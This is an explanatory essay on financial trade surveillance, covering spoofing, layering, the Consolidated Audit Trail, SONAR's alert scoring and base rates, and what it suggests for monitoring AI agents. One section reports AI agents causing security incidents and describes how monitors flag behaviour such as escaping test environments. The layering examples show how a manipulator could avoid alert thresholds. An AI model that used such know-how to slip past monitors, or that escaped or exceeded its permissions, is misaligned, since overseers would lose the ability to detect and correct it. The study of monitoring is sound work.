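# Monitoring AI Agents: Lessons from Financial Trade Surveillance

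## What is trade surveillance, and why compare AI agents with traders?

In trade surveillance, software searches all orders and trades for signs of prohibited conduct and flags a small number of suspicious cases for people to review. Banks, brokers, exchanges and regulators do this, and the law often requires them to. AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions through software tools, and their developers have started to build similar monitoring systems. Whether trade surveillance is a useful guide to monitoring agents depends on the details, starting with what an order is.

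### Orders, trades and cancellations

Someone who wants to buy shares on an exchange sends it an order. A limit order specifies a quantity and the worst price the sender will accept, while a market order is an instruction to trade immediately at the best price available. Limit orders that cannot trade yet wait in the order book. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) defines the order book as the set of all outstanding buy and sell orders for an asset, sorted by price and then by arrival time.

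*Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) gives an example with Microsoft shares. The highest price any waiting buyer offers (the bid) is $24.062 and the lowest any waiting seller will take (the ask) is $24.069, so nothing trades. Then a buy order arrives for 2,000 shares at up to $24.08. The buyer gets 1,700 shares from the waiting sell orders at or below that price, paying each seller's named price. The order for the other 300 shares stays open at $24.08, which becomes the new bid, and the new ask is $24.09. Other traders can see that the price has moved, and many will adjust their orders.

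Until an order trades, its sender can cancel it, and most orders end that way. *Equity Market Speed Relative to Order Placement*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reports on cancellations and trades of waiting orders on most US stock exchanges in the last quarter of 2013. Cancellations made up 95.6% of these events and trades 4.4%, or about 22 cancellations for every trade. For orders more than half a percent away from the best price, the ratio was 117 to one. The exact ratio will have changed since then, but cancellations are so common that a surveillance system that treated every one as suspicious would be useless, and the best-known form of manipulation is hard to spot.

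### The main offences

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to buy cheaply enters a large sell order, waits for nervous sellers to lower their prices, buys from them, and cancels the sell order before anyone can take it. Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices on one side of the market. The same trader might place fake sell orders at five prices to make supply look large throughout the order book. In a wash trade, the same party is in effect both buyer and seller. For example, a speculator might sell 10,000 shares from one of his accounts to another to make a rarely traded stock look actively traded.

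Insider dealing, or "insider trading" in the US, is trading on price-sensitive information that is not public. For example, Tyler Loudon overheard his wife, a lawyer at the oil company BP, working from home on the purchase of Travel Centers of America. He bought 46,000 Travel Centers shares before the announcement and made $1.76 million. *Insider Trading Detection* (2024), a podcast by FINRA, the self-regulatory body of the US brokerage industry, describes the case.

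Spoofing differs from ordinary cancelling in what the trader intended when placing the order. Under May 2013 guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and swaps, the trader must have intended to cancel the order before execution, so recklessness is not enough for a violation. Cancelling the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is lawful. Industry groups wanted partial fills to count as proof of innocence, but the CFTC declined because a trader can intend to cancel a whole order and have part of it filled first. It also declined to require a pattern, so a single order can be a violation. To judge intent, it looks at market conditions at the time, the trader's habits, how often the orders filled and other relevant facts.

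Two traders can send an exchange identical messages, one lawfully and the other unlawfully, so no rule based only on the messages can distinguish them with certainty.

### From alert to prosecution

Suppose a client of a London bank buys a corporate bond on Monday, and on Wednesday its price jumps. *Market Watch 79* (2024), a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes one firm's model for detecting such cases. The model was meant to raise an alert when the price moved by at least a set percentage within a set period after a trade. It did not take news into account, so the person reviewing the alert had to judge whether an announcement explained the move.

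That person is usually an analyst in the firm's compliance department. The analyst looks for innocent explanations and for a link between the client and someone who knew about the announcement in advance. The client might buy this bond every month, for example, or newspapers might have been predicting the announcement for weeks. Analysts close most cases at this stage. An analyst who can't explain the trade passes it to a more senior colleague. If the firm then decides it has a reasonable suspicion, it must send the FCA a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). Some cases begin without software, when somebody on the trading floor notices something odd and tells compliance.

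The FCA makes an initial assessment of every STOR, which it aims to finish within 30 days. It then either closes the matter or opens a preliminary review to gather more information, and it may also pass the report to a regulator abroad. The average time from receipt to the end of any review was 80 days in 2024, down from 122 in 2022, according to the FCA's freedom-of-information reply *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). If the suspicion remains, the FCA can appoint investigators, who may pursue a regulatory case, a criminal case or both at once. The FCA's *Market abuse* lists the possible civil penalties as unlimited fines and a ban from the industry, and the criminal penalty as up to ten years in prison.

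Very few reports get that far. The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 3,124 concerned insider dealing and 679 market manipulation. In the financial year 2025/26 it opened three enforcement operations in the category that covers market abuse, and it had 22 open at the end of March 2026. These figures don't give a success rate, because the two periods differ, one operation can involve several people, and an investigation can start from something other than a STOR. A closed case doesn't mean that the firm was wrong to report it, but firms will seldom find out from a court whether their suspicions were correct.

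In the US, insider-trading cases often go through FINRA, whose investigators start from a piece of market-moving news and work back through the trading that came before it. They may have to narrow millions of trades around one announcement to the most suspicious accounts. They then look for connections between the account holders and people who knew the news in advance, using sources such as social media and data on who lives near whom. An investigation takes about six to eight months and leads to a referral of 10 to 30 pages. In 2023, FINRA made more than 450 insider-trading referrals to the SEC and other authorities. Sometimes the inquiry itself produces evidence, as when FINRA asked BP about the role of Loudon's wife in the deal. She asked her husband why, and he confessed to her.

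### Who watches, and what the law requires

The firm knows its clients and employees, but it sees only the business it handles itself. An exchange sees everybody's orders on its own book but little of what the same people do elsewhere. That is a problem because a manipulator can place the misleading order on one exchange and profit on another. FINRA fills part of that gap. The US securities exchanges pay it to watch for insider trading on their behalf, and it can follow an order across all of them. According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, it processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024 and sent 1,369 market abuse referrals to other authorities over the year. Government regulators oversee the firms, the exchanges and FINRA. They receive the reports and can punish misconduct, and some also run their own surveillance. The FCA, for example, analyses order book data and the transaction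 reports that firms send it.

Article 16 of the UK Market Abuse Regulation (UK MAR) requires trading venues to have effective systems to prevent and detect market abuse. Firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must have effective systems to detect and report it. These firms must notify the FCA "without delay" once they reasonably suspect abuse, even if the trade took place outside an exchange.

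The practical requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016), an EU technical standard that the UK kept after Brexit. A firm must be able to analyse every transaction and every order, including orders that clients changed or cancelled and those that a venue rejected. Its system must produce alerts and cover the full range of its trading. The firm must also ensure "an appropriate level of human analysis", which is open to interpretation. For five years, it must keep a record of each case it examined and its reasons for reporting it or not, so that a regulator can later check decisions not to report. It may hire an outside company to generate the alerts, but it stays fully responsible and must keep enough expertise to judge that company's work.

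US futures law covers similar ground in one sentence. Regulation 166.3 (eCFR, *Customer Protection Rules*) requires firms registered with the CFTC to "diligently supervise" how their staff and agents handle customer accounts and conduct the rest of the firm's business. It doesn't mention software, alerts or analysts, but the CFTC applies it to trade surveillance. In May 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities admitted to supervision failures from 2014 through 2023 and agreed to a $200 million penalty, up to half of which it could offset with payments to other regulators. CFTC commissioner Kristin Johnson stressed that relying on outside suppliers is no defence (*Statement of Commissioner Kristin N. Johnson on Settlement Agreement Resolving Enforcement Action*, 2024). A US futures firm with only Regulation 166.3 to go on would have to learn from other firms' settlements much of what its surveillance system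 has to do, which a UK firm can read in advance.

### AI agents and their monitors

The legal blog Inside Privacy, summarising the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describes AI agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. An agent asked to fix a bug in a program might open files, run commands, read the results, change some code and try again, perhaps hundreds of times, without a person approving each step. The full record of what the agent was told, saw and did during a run is its trajectory, which some developers call a transcript. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that examines trajectories for prohibited behaviour, such as deleting records the agent had no permission to touch or getting out of a test environment and onto the internet.

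A 2026 search by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an idea of the scale. After finding that its models had caused security incidents affecting outside parties, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search again found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. This was a special investigation, but the company also routinely monitors agents after the fact, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that it extended this monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents.

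Anyone who has worked in a bank's compliance department would recognise this arrangement, in which a quick filter checks everything and a more careful review covers what the filter catches. Traders and agents also both take far more actions than people could ever read, and known violations are a tiny share of the total. FINRA's figures for 2024 work out at about one referral per 130 billion market events (assuming 250 trading days), and Anthropic's search at one known incident per 120 million transcripts. These rates count only what somebody found, and they are not comparable with each other, since a market event may be a single cancelled order and a transcript may hold hours of work.

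Intent is also hard to judge in both fields. A deleted file can be sabotage, a blunder or what the user wanted, much as a cancelled order can be spoofing or a change of mind. Whether or not an agent has intentions, a reviewer has to use context and patterns of behaviour to tell an accident from something the agent would do again, as the CFTC does with traders. Human reviewers in both fields see only the small share of cases that software passes to them, so they will probably never see what it misses.

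The idea that these similarities are close enough for methods to carry over is a hypothesis, although some people have already proposed copying particular financial controls. It could fail in some obvious ways. A trader knows that spoofing is a crime and can go to prison for it, but nobody knows of an equivalent threat that would work on an agent. Orders have a fixed format with a price and a quantity, whereas an agent can do almost anything that software can do, so violations are much harder to define in advance. AI developers have one advantage, which is that a trajectory includes the agent's instructions and often the reasoning it wrote before acting. A surveillance analyst with only an order book has nothing like that. How useful the reasoning is as evidence depends on whether it reflects what actually drove the action.

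## How does a surveillance system turn orders into alerts?

Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a larger firm, which sends 600 shares to one exchange and 400 to another. The 600 trade immediately. The larger firm changes the price of the other 400 twice and then cancels them. The broker, the larger firm and the two exchanges each hold records of part of the order's history, with their own order numbers and times from their own clocks. Somebody has to combine these records into the order's full history, or lifecycle, before software can judge whether the cancellation was suspicious.

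### Order lifecycles and the Consolidated Audit Trail

For decades, US regulators had no good way to do this. They sent brokers questionnaires about their trades, known as blue sheets after the colour of the paper, and in the late 1980s they moved to an electronic version that they still use. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the electronic blue sheets cover only executed trades. They are therefore little help in detecting spoofing or layering, where the misleading orders aren't executed.

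A 1996 settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which later became FINRA, to build an audit trail that included orders. A group of options exchanges had to do the same in 2000. Combining these sources was still slow and prone to error, so in 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a single trail for the whole market. They reported in July 2024 that this Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was complete. It covers shares and listed options but not futures.

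Firms and exchanges report to the CAT whenever they receive, route, change, execute or cancel an order. When one firm passes an order to another, both report the handover, and the CAT uses the order numbers in the two reports to link them. It links each later handover in the same way and gives the whole chain one number. In the example above, the chain starts with the investor's order, splits in two, and ends with a trade on one exchange and a cancellation on the other. A single wrong order number can break the chain, and then the CAT can't trace the 400 cancelled shares back to the investor.

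The events also have to be in the right order, since it matters whether a trader cancelled her sell orders before or after she bought. An NASD notice on FINRA's website gave firms until August 1998 to synchronise their computer clocks and until July 1999 for mechanical ones. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, and within one second for those used only for manual orders, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day. Even then, two clocks that are each off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions would differ by 100 milliseconds, so if two firms record events 80 milliseconds apart, nobody can be sure which came first.

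Finally, the software has to link orders that come from the same person. A manipulator can place misleading sell orders through one broker and buy through another, so that neither broker sees both sets of orders. The CAT gives each customer an anonymous identifier, which lets a regulator follow that customer's trading across brokers and accounts without knowing the customer's name.

### Cost, privacy and the courts

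The SEC's 2016 plan for the CAT anticipated 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. (FINRA's figure of 716 billion a day for the same year presumably includes other data.) Much of the growth comes from options, where the median number of quotes per day rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

The CAT has also cost more than expected. The SEC estimated about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges and FINRA approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, they budgeted $156 million for 2026, and by March the figure had fallen to about $147 million, according to SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade group. The SEC announced further cuts that month (reproduced in RegAlert, 2026), including that exchanges no longer report the messages they reject.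 This saves money, but it leaves out a kind of order that EU rules require firms to analyse.

The original plan also had the CAT collect customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC waived some of this in 2020 and more in 2025. In January 2026 it dropped the requirement permanently and let the exchanges and FINRA delete what they had already collected. Investigators now have to ask the broker for a customer's name. The CAT still has critics. The American Securities Association, an industry group, calls it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and CEI, a free-market think tank, argues that it exceeds the SEC's legal powers and threatens Americans' rights. Randall reports in *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor identifiers* (2026) that a leak of SEC case files prompted new calls to remove retail investors'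 identifiers too.

Removing names slows investigations but probably does little harm to detection, because the software needs only to link accounts that belong to the same person. Removing the anonymous identifiers would harm detection much more. A manipulator who used two brokers would then look like two unrelated customers, one who cancelled sell orders and another who bought shares.

The courts have mostly dealt with who pays for the CAT. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's funding model, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers. FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes the replacement, which splits the cost of each transaction equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged the CAT's funding again in March 2026. Plaintiffs in a separate class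 action in Texas dispute the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the CAT itself and fund it with money from Congress. According to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026), firms would still report substantially the same information. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing rule applies in the meantime.

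### How NASD designed its alerts

NASD was using computers to search for misconduct long before the CAT existed, and its staff published unusually detailed accounts of their methods. *Improving and Measuring the Performance of a Securities Industry Surveillance System* (1990) describes a design that compares each security with its own past. Suppose a stock usually trades 20,000 shares a day, give or take 5,000. A day with 50,000 shares is then very unusual, although Microsoft trades that many in a few quiet minutes. The design adjusts for movements in the whole market, so a stock that rises by 6% when everything else rises by 5% doesn't stand out. It also accounts for the timing of news, because heavy trading is normal after an announcement, but just before one it may mean that somebody already knew the news.

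In the summer of 1997 NASD began using the Advanced-Detection System (ADS), which searched trades and quotes for patterns in how brokerage firms behaved. Associated Press' *Computers Hone Nasd Oversight* (1998) describes a trade that ADS flagged as possible collusion between two firms. A customer had paid more than $70,000 for a block of stock that his broker had bought from another firm minutes earlier for much less. Dale Kirkland, an NASD analyst, explained that a case against a broker required proof of intent, so NASD looked for "a pattern of speeding over time" instead of writing a ticket for one offence.

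*The NASD Regulation Advanced-Detection System (ADS)* (Kirkland, Senator and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system processed about 2 million transactions a day, "generating over 10,000 breaks", NASD's word for alerts. This could mean over 10,000 alerts a day or over 10,000 since the system started, and the difference matters when estimating how many alerts people can handle.

The 10,000 alerts are much more likely to be a running total than a daily figure. Alerts from another NASD system of the period took 30 to 60 minutes each to review. Even at 30 minutes, reviewing 10,000 alerts a day would take more than 600 people working eight-hour days, and NASD's entire regulatory arm had about 1,600 employees. NASD could have generated thousands of alerts a day and ignored most of them. A year earlier, however, the developers had put the figure at over 7,000, which fits a running total. If 10,000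 is the total for the first year and a half, it comes to fewer than 30 alerts per trading day.

The best-documented system is SONAR, which NASD built to find insider dealing and fraud and began using in December 2001. Each day, it read 8,500 to 10,000 news stories and about 1,000 company filings, evaluated the prices and trading volumes of 25,000 securities, and produced 50 to 60 alerts (Goldberg, Kirkland and colleagues, *The NASD Securities Observation, News Analysis & Regulation System (SONAR)*, 2003).

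SONAR first extracted companies and events, such as mergers or new products, from the text. It matched different spellings of company names and checked whether each story was new, since old news gives nobody a trading advantage. Then it combined the news with market data into a score between 0 and 1 for each security on each day. It had about 15 scoring formulas, each for a particular offence and part of the market.

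The system calculates the scores using logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of evidence by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and computes the score as 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, using invented weights, that z starts at −6 and gains 0.2 for every percentage point of unusual price movement, 0.5 for every multiple of normal volume, and 2 if there was merger news. A stock that moves 15% on four times its normal volume, with merger news, has z = −6 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 1 and a score of 0.73. Without the news, z is −1 and the score is 0.27. With an alert threshold of 0.5, the system would issue an alert only in the case with merger news.

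SONAR replaced a system called SWAT, which NASD had used since 1988. Over four months, SWAT raised 10,247 alerts, and analysts selected 59 for further review. In a similar period, SONAR raised 4,829 alerts and analysts selected 180, while the time needed to check an alert fell to 15 to 20 minutes. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which gave SONAR an award, called it three times more accurate. The number of alerts selected did roughly triple, but the share selected rose more than sixfold. AAAI also describes the 180 cases as referrals to the SEC or the Justice Department, but Goldberg and colleagues say only that they were selected for review and possible prosecution. The developers acknowledge that a falling stock market, with more fraud and more insiders trying to avoid losses, probably explains part of the increase.

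### The logic of an insider-dealing alert

SONAR looked for days on which someone might have used inside information, and analysts found out who had been trading only at the end, by asking brokers for account details. A bank can start with the client, because it knows who placed each order. It could raise an alert if all of the following are true (the numbers here and in the rules below are illustrative):

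- A company publishes important news, and within a day its share price moves by at least 10% more than the market.
- In the ten trading days before the news, a client traded in the direction that turned out to be profitable.
- The client made or saved at least $10,000.
- The trade was at least three times the client's usual size.

For example, a takeover bid lifts a share's price from $40 to $50, a 25% rise, on a day when the market rises by 1%. Six trading days earlier, a client who normally trades about $8,000 at a time bought 1,000 shares at $39. He has gained $11,000 on a trade almost five times his usual size, so the system raises an alert.

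If he had bought the shares 12 trading days before the news, the rule would not have caught him. The bank could extend the period to 30 trading days, but then the rule would also catch many ordinary investors who happened to buy in those six weeks. SONAR chose the period separately for each case. It calculated two moving averages of the price, one that reacted quickly to new prices and one that reacted slowly. The point where they crossed suggested when the trend had changed, and so when an insider might have started trading.

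The kind of news also helps identify likely insider trading. More than 85% of NASD's past insider-trading cases involved announcements of products, earnings, regulatory decisions or mergers, or the publication of research reports. A system that gives extra weight to these will work well for most cases that resemble past ones, but it will do worse when an insider profits from unusual news, such as a forthcoming lawsuit.

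### The logic of a wash-trading alert

Wash trades leave the traders' combined holdings roughly unchanged, so the rule has to detect trading that has this effect. It might raise an alert if linked accounts trade at least 5,000 shares with each other in a day, these trades make up at least 10% of the day's volume in that stock, and the accounts' combined holdings change by no more than 5% of the amount traded. A speculator who sells 10,000 shares from one of his accounts to another, in a stock that trades 50,000 shares a day, easily meets all three conditions.

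The hard part is deciding which accounts are linked. In *Research Challenges and Needed Resources for Data Mining in Financial Market Regulation*, a presentation he gave while working at FINRA, Goldberg (2007) lists wash trading among the offences that depend on hidden relationships. The CAT's customer identifier should connect two accounts in the speculator's own name, but the identifiers differ if one account belongs to his brother-in-law or to a company he secretly controls. Shared names or addresses might have revealed the link, but the CAT no longer holds them. The software then has to infer the relationship from behaviour, for example from the two accounts trading with each other far more often than chance would explain.

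More accounts make this harder. If A sells to B, B sells to C and C sells back to A, all three end up where they started, but no two of them have traded in both directions. A rule that flags two accounts trading back and forth misses the circle. A thousand accounts form about 500,000 pairs but 166 million groups of three, so nobody would want to check every group. A broad definition of a link between accounts, on the other hand, causes false alerts. Two departments of a large bank may trade with each other on an anonymous exchange without knowing it, and each may have a good reason for its order.

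### A layering rule on a small order book

A simple rule against layering could raise an alert when one customer:

- has sell orders waiting at three or more prices,
- accounts for at least 30% of all shares waiting for sale,
- buys shares while these sell orders are waiting, and
- cancels at least 90% of the sell orders within two seconds of buying.

A mirror image of the rule would cover misleading buy orders. Suppose that the order book for a stock looks like this:

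| Price | Shares waiting to be bought | Shares waiting to be sold |
|---|---|---|
| $20.06 | | 1,000 |
| $20.05 | | 900 |
| $20.04 | | 600 |
| $20.00 | 700 | |
| $19.99 | 900 | |
| $19.98 | 1,000 | |

A manipulator wants to buy 500 shares for less than the $20.04 that sellers are asking. He enters a buy order at $20.01 and then three sell orders of 2,000 shares each, at $20.05, $20.06 and $20.07. The number of shares for sale jumps from 2,500 to 8,500, and 71% of them are his. Another trader sees this supply, worries that the price is about to fall and sells him 500 shares at $20.01. One and a half seconds later, the manipulator cancels his sell orders by hand. He has saved three cents a share, or $15, so he will have to do this many times to make it worthwhile.

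An honest market maker can also meet all four conditions, even though she is willing to trade at every price she offers. Her business is to offer to buy and sell throughout the day and earn the difference between the two prices. Starting from the same order book, she offers to buy 500 shares at each of $20.01, $20.00 and $19.99, and to sell 500 at each of $20.03, $20.04 and $20.05. Her sell orders make up 1,500 of the 4,000 shares for sale, or 37.5%. Somebody then sells her 500 shares at $20.01. She takes this as a sign that the price may be falling, so a fifth of a second later her software cancels all three sell orders and replaces each with one a cent lower.

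The compliance team might try to reduce false positives by shortening the two-second limit:

| Time allowed between buying and cancelling | Manipulator (1.5 seconds) | Market maker (0.2 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Alert | Alert |
| 1 second | No alert | Alert |
| 0.1 seconds | No alert | No alert |

Changing the time limit to one second makes the rule worse, because it then misses the manipulator but still flags the market maker. Any limit that catches him also catches her, since her software is faster than he is by hand. A team that looked only at the total number of alerts would see it fall by half and might think the change had worked.

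Returning the limit to two seconds and raising the required share of sell orders from 30% to 50% does separate them. The market maker, at 37.5%, no longer triggers an alert, while the manipulator, at 71%, still does. But he can avoid the new threshold by reducing each sell order to 700 shares, which lowers his share to 46%, though smaller orders will also frighten fewer sellers. In a rarely traded stock where others offer only 300 shares, the honest market maker's 1,500 are 83% of the total, so she triggers an alert again.

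Requiring a repeated pattern, as NASD did, would not solve this either. The market maker may move her prices hundreds of times a day, so a rule that requires five episodes would still flag her, but it might miss someone who manipulates only occasionally. It would be more useful to check whether a customer immediately replaces the cancelled orders or offers similar amounts on both sides. These checks would distinguish the market maker, who does both, from the manipulator, who does neither, but he could learn to do both.

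### Setting the thresholds

Choosing the thresholds is called calibration, and it depends partly on how many people are available to read the alerts. Goldberg and colleagues report that NASD tuned SONAR to produce as many alerts as its analysts could evaluate. When the quality of the alerts improved, NASD could lower the thresholds to let in more doubtful cases.

Every week, a group of analysts also checked a selection of SONAR's alerts and near misses, cases that fell just short of an alert. They labeled each case as wanted or unwanted, and the developers used the labels to adjust the weights in the scoring formulas. Near misses are important because alerts alone can't show that a threshold is too strict. If the compliance team in the layering example had set the limit at one second and then checked cancellations of up to two seconds, it would have found the manipulator.

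Surveillance teams also have to recalibrate alert thresholds as market volume grows. SONAR raised roughly one alert for every 100,000 trades. At the same rate per event, the CAT's volume in 2024 would have produced about six million alerts a day, though the comparison is crude because most CAT events aren't trades. FINRA handled 66.7 billion records a day in 2018, 87% more than in the previous year, according to LeapRate. Reviewing the alerts from a rule that flagged a constant share of records would have taken almost twice as many analysts within a year.

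### Fixed rules, baselines and machine learning

The layering rule above is a fixed rule, which applies the same thresholds to every stock and customer. A baseline instead compares activity with what is normal for that stock or customer, or for similar ones. Machine learning derives the weights or patterns from past cases. Most systems mix these approaches. SONAR used machine learning to set its weights, compared many of its inputs with a baseline, and extracted events from the news using rules written by experts.

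Fixed rules need no labelled cases, meaning past cases that somebody has marked as suspicious or harmless, although a few known violations are useful for testing. They are also the easiest to explain. An analyst can write that the client had sell orders at three prices, bought 500 shares and cancelled the orders 1.5 seconds later. Anyone can check that against the records, and the firm has to keep its reasons on file anyway. But a rule finds only what its author thought of, and a coding error can stop it from producing alerts for years. One threshold also rarely suits both a busy stock and a quiet one.

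A baseline requires a client's trading history but no labeled examples, so it is useful for kinds of misconduct with hardly any proven cases. Its alerts are still simple to explain, for example that a client traded five times her usual amount. But a new client has no history, and someone who has manipulated prices every day for a year looks normal compared with his own past trading. Comparing clients with their peers helps with both problems if the peers are well chosen. A market maker, for example, looks suspicious when compared with ordinary investors but not when compared with other market makers.

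Goldberg gives an example from the bond market in which peers are essential. A broker bought a bond at $70.40 and sold it to a customer at $73.40, a markup of about 4.3%. NASD's rule required a fair price in view of all relevant circumstances, which a programmer can't turn directly into a threshold. The broker argued that there had been few trades in the bond, but 34 other firms had made 260 trades in it over about a week, 62 of them on the same day. The broker's markup was by far the highest among comparable trades. The broker also said that volatility had made the bond harder to price, but the records showed that the purchase had taken only 12 minutes. Starting from the alert, FINRA's staff concluded that the case should count as a violation, based mostly on what other firms had done in the same market.

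Machine learning that learns to tell suspicious cases from harmless ones needs labelled cases the most. (Other forms look for outliers and work much like baselines.) In one weekly calibration, SONAR's formulas correctly classified 94% of 201 cases. The formulas flagged 84 of the 89 cases that analysts wanted to see and 7 of the 112 they didn't. SWAT had never done better than about 60%. The developers credit the improvement to adding news, which suggests that better inputs contributed more than the learning method did.

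That 94% is a weaker result than it seems. Almost half of the sample were wanted cases, whereas in daily use analysts took fewer than 4% of SONAR's alerts further, because suspicious cases are much rarer in the market. The labels are also only opinions, since a case counted as wanted if the analysts thought it deserved an alert, whether or not anyone had broken the law. A system that learns from such labels gets better at predicting what its analysts will find interesting, and it will miss the kinds of cases they miss. Court judgments would be more reliable labels, but they are few and arrive years later.

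An analyst can explain alerts from some machine-learning models more easily than others. With logistic regression, she can list how much each piece of evidence added to the score. In the earlier example, the price movement contributed 3, the volume 2 and the merger news 2. With a neural network that combines thousands of inputs, she may have to work out a reason from the records afterwards, and that reason may not be what triggered the alert. NASD considered relying more on machine learning, especially to read the news, but it preferred hand-written rules where feasible because analysts had to document their investigations. Goldberg wanted methods whose findings FINRA could present in court.

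Those arguments are about 20 years old, and machine learning has improved enormously since then, but FINRA and the exchanges publish little that would let anyone compare SONAR's results with those of current systems. Their recent figures are mostly about volume. PYMNTS's *NYSE Sees Record Message Volumes as AI Fuels Trading* quotes the president of the New York Stock Exchange, who said the exchange received about 350 billion order messages on a volatile day when she started the job and 1.2 trillion on the peak day in April 2025. She attributed the rise partly to trading that uses AI. These figures show how much more there is to search, but not whether the newer methods find more misconduct.

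## Why are most alerts false, and what does that do to reviewers?

The market maker in the layering example did nothing wrong, but she triggered the same alert as the manipulator. Honest traders vastly outnumber manipulators, so even a rule that rarely flags honest traders can raise far more false alerts than true ones.

### The base rate

Suppose a surveillance system checks 10 million order sequences a day, and 1 in 100,000 of them breaks the rules. (Nobody knows the real share, or base rate.) If the system catches 90% of the 100 violations (its recall), it raises 90 correct alerts. If it also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 lawful sequences (its false-positive rate), it raises about 10,000 false alerts. Fewer than 1% of its alerts then point to a violation. At the 15 to 20 minutes that a SONAR alert took, reviewing a day's alerts would take 315 to 420 analysts working eight-hour days.

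Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Violations with an alert make up p × r of all sequences, and lawful sequences with an alert make up (1 − p) × f. Precision is the violations' share of the two together:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Precision reaches 50% when f = p × r / (1 − p), where p is the share of orders that are unlawful, r is the share of unlawful orders the system flags, and f is the share of lawful orders it flags. In the example, f is 0.0009% at that point, so the system would have to flag about 110 times fewer lawful orders.

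| False-positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.0009% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Better recall hardly helps. If the system caught all 100 violations at the original false-positive rate, precision would rise from 0.9% to 1%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. The paper assumes a small office that generates a million log records a day, and two attempted break-ins that each leave traces in ten records. Even if the software catches every trace, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision is 58%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is about 2%,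 and Axelsson thought that at that level nobody would care when the alarm went off. He doubted that any system could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch at least half of the intrusions. He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers write more records without attracting proportionally more intruders. The same could happen in markets if most of the growth in messages comes from lawful trading software.

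Because violations are rare, the absence of an alert also looks reassuring. In the example, a sequence without an alert is lawful 99.9999% of the time. But that figure would still be 99.999% for a system that never raised an alert, so it is almost useless for judging how many violations a system misses.

### How many alerts lead to a case

Regulators mostly publish how many reports they receive, not how many alerts firms closed without reporting. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1988), by the US Congress's auditors, counts both the possible insider dealing cases that four organisations looked at in 1985 and 1986 and the cases they referred to the SEC. Those organisations oversaw about 90% of US trading volume.

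| Organisation | Initial inquiries | Referrals to the SEC | Inquiries per referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange | 14,800 | 78 | 190 |
| American Stock Exchange | 22,214 | 76 | 292 |
| NASD | 28,398 | 207 | 137 |
| Chicago Board Options Exchange | 17,811 | 107 | 166 |
| Total | 83,223 | 468 | 178 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, and the American Stock Exchange's figure leaves out 36 options referrals, most of which it made by phone. Analysts at the Chicago exchange started from company news instead of alerts, then looked at the trading that came before it. The exchange still needed about as many inquiries per referral as the others, which suggests that crude alert software was not the main reason so few inquiries led to referrals.

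Many of the alerts had ordinary explanations. The company had just made an announcement, one large trade had pushed up the volume, a newspaper column had recommended the stock, or another company's discovery had lifted the whole industry. Sometimes the staff had to ask the company for an explanation, and the American Stock Exchange contacted companies about unusual trading 856 times in 1985.

The SEC opened inquiries or investigations into 208 of the 468 referrals (the summary of the same report gives 203), or one for every 400 initial inquiries. It turned down 253, including 48 only because the traders had made little or no profit, 12 only because nobody had linked them to an insider, and 5 only because the referral was too old. The other 188 had some combination of these problems. These reasons don't show that the traders were innocent, so counting every alert that doesn't lead to a case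 as false makes surveillance look less accurate than it is.

Better software can greatly reduce the proportion of false alerts. NASD's analysts selected one in 174 SWAT alerts for further review but one in 27 SONAR alerts, although selection for review is a much lower standard than referral.

The UK's figures count cases at a later stage, since a firm has normally investigated a case before sending a STOR. ACA Global's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report* gives a total of 4,527 STORs for 2024. The total fell by 16% to 3,806 in 2025. The EU's latest figures also fell slightly (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). Less abuse, better filtering or worse surveillance could each cause such a fall. The FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open on 30 September 2025.

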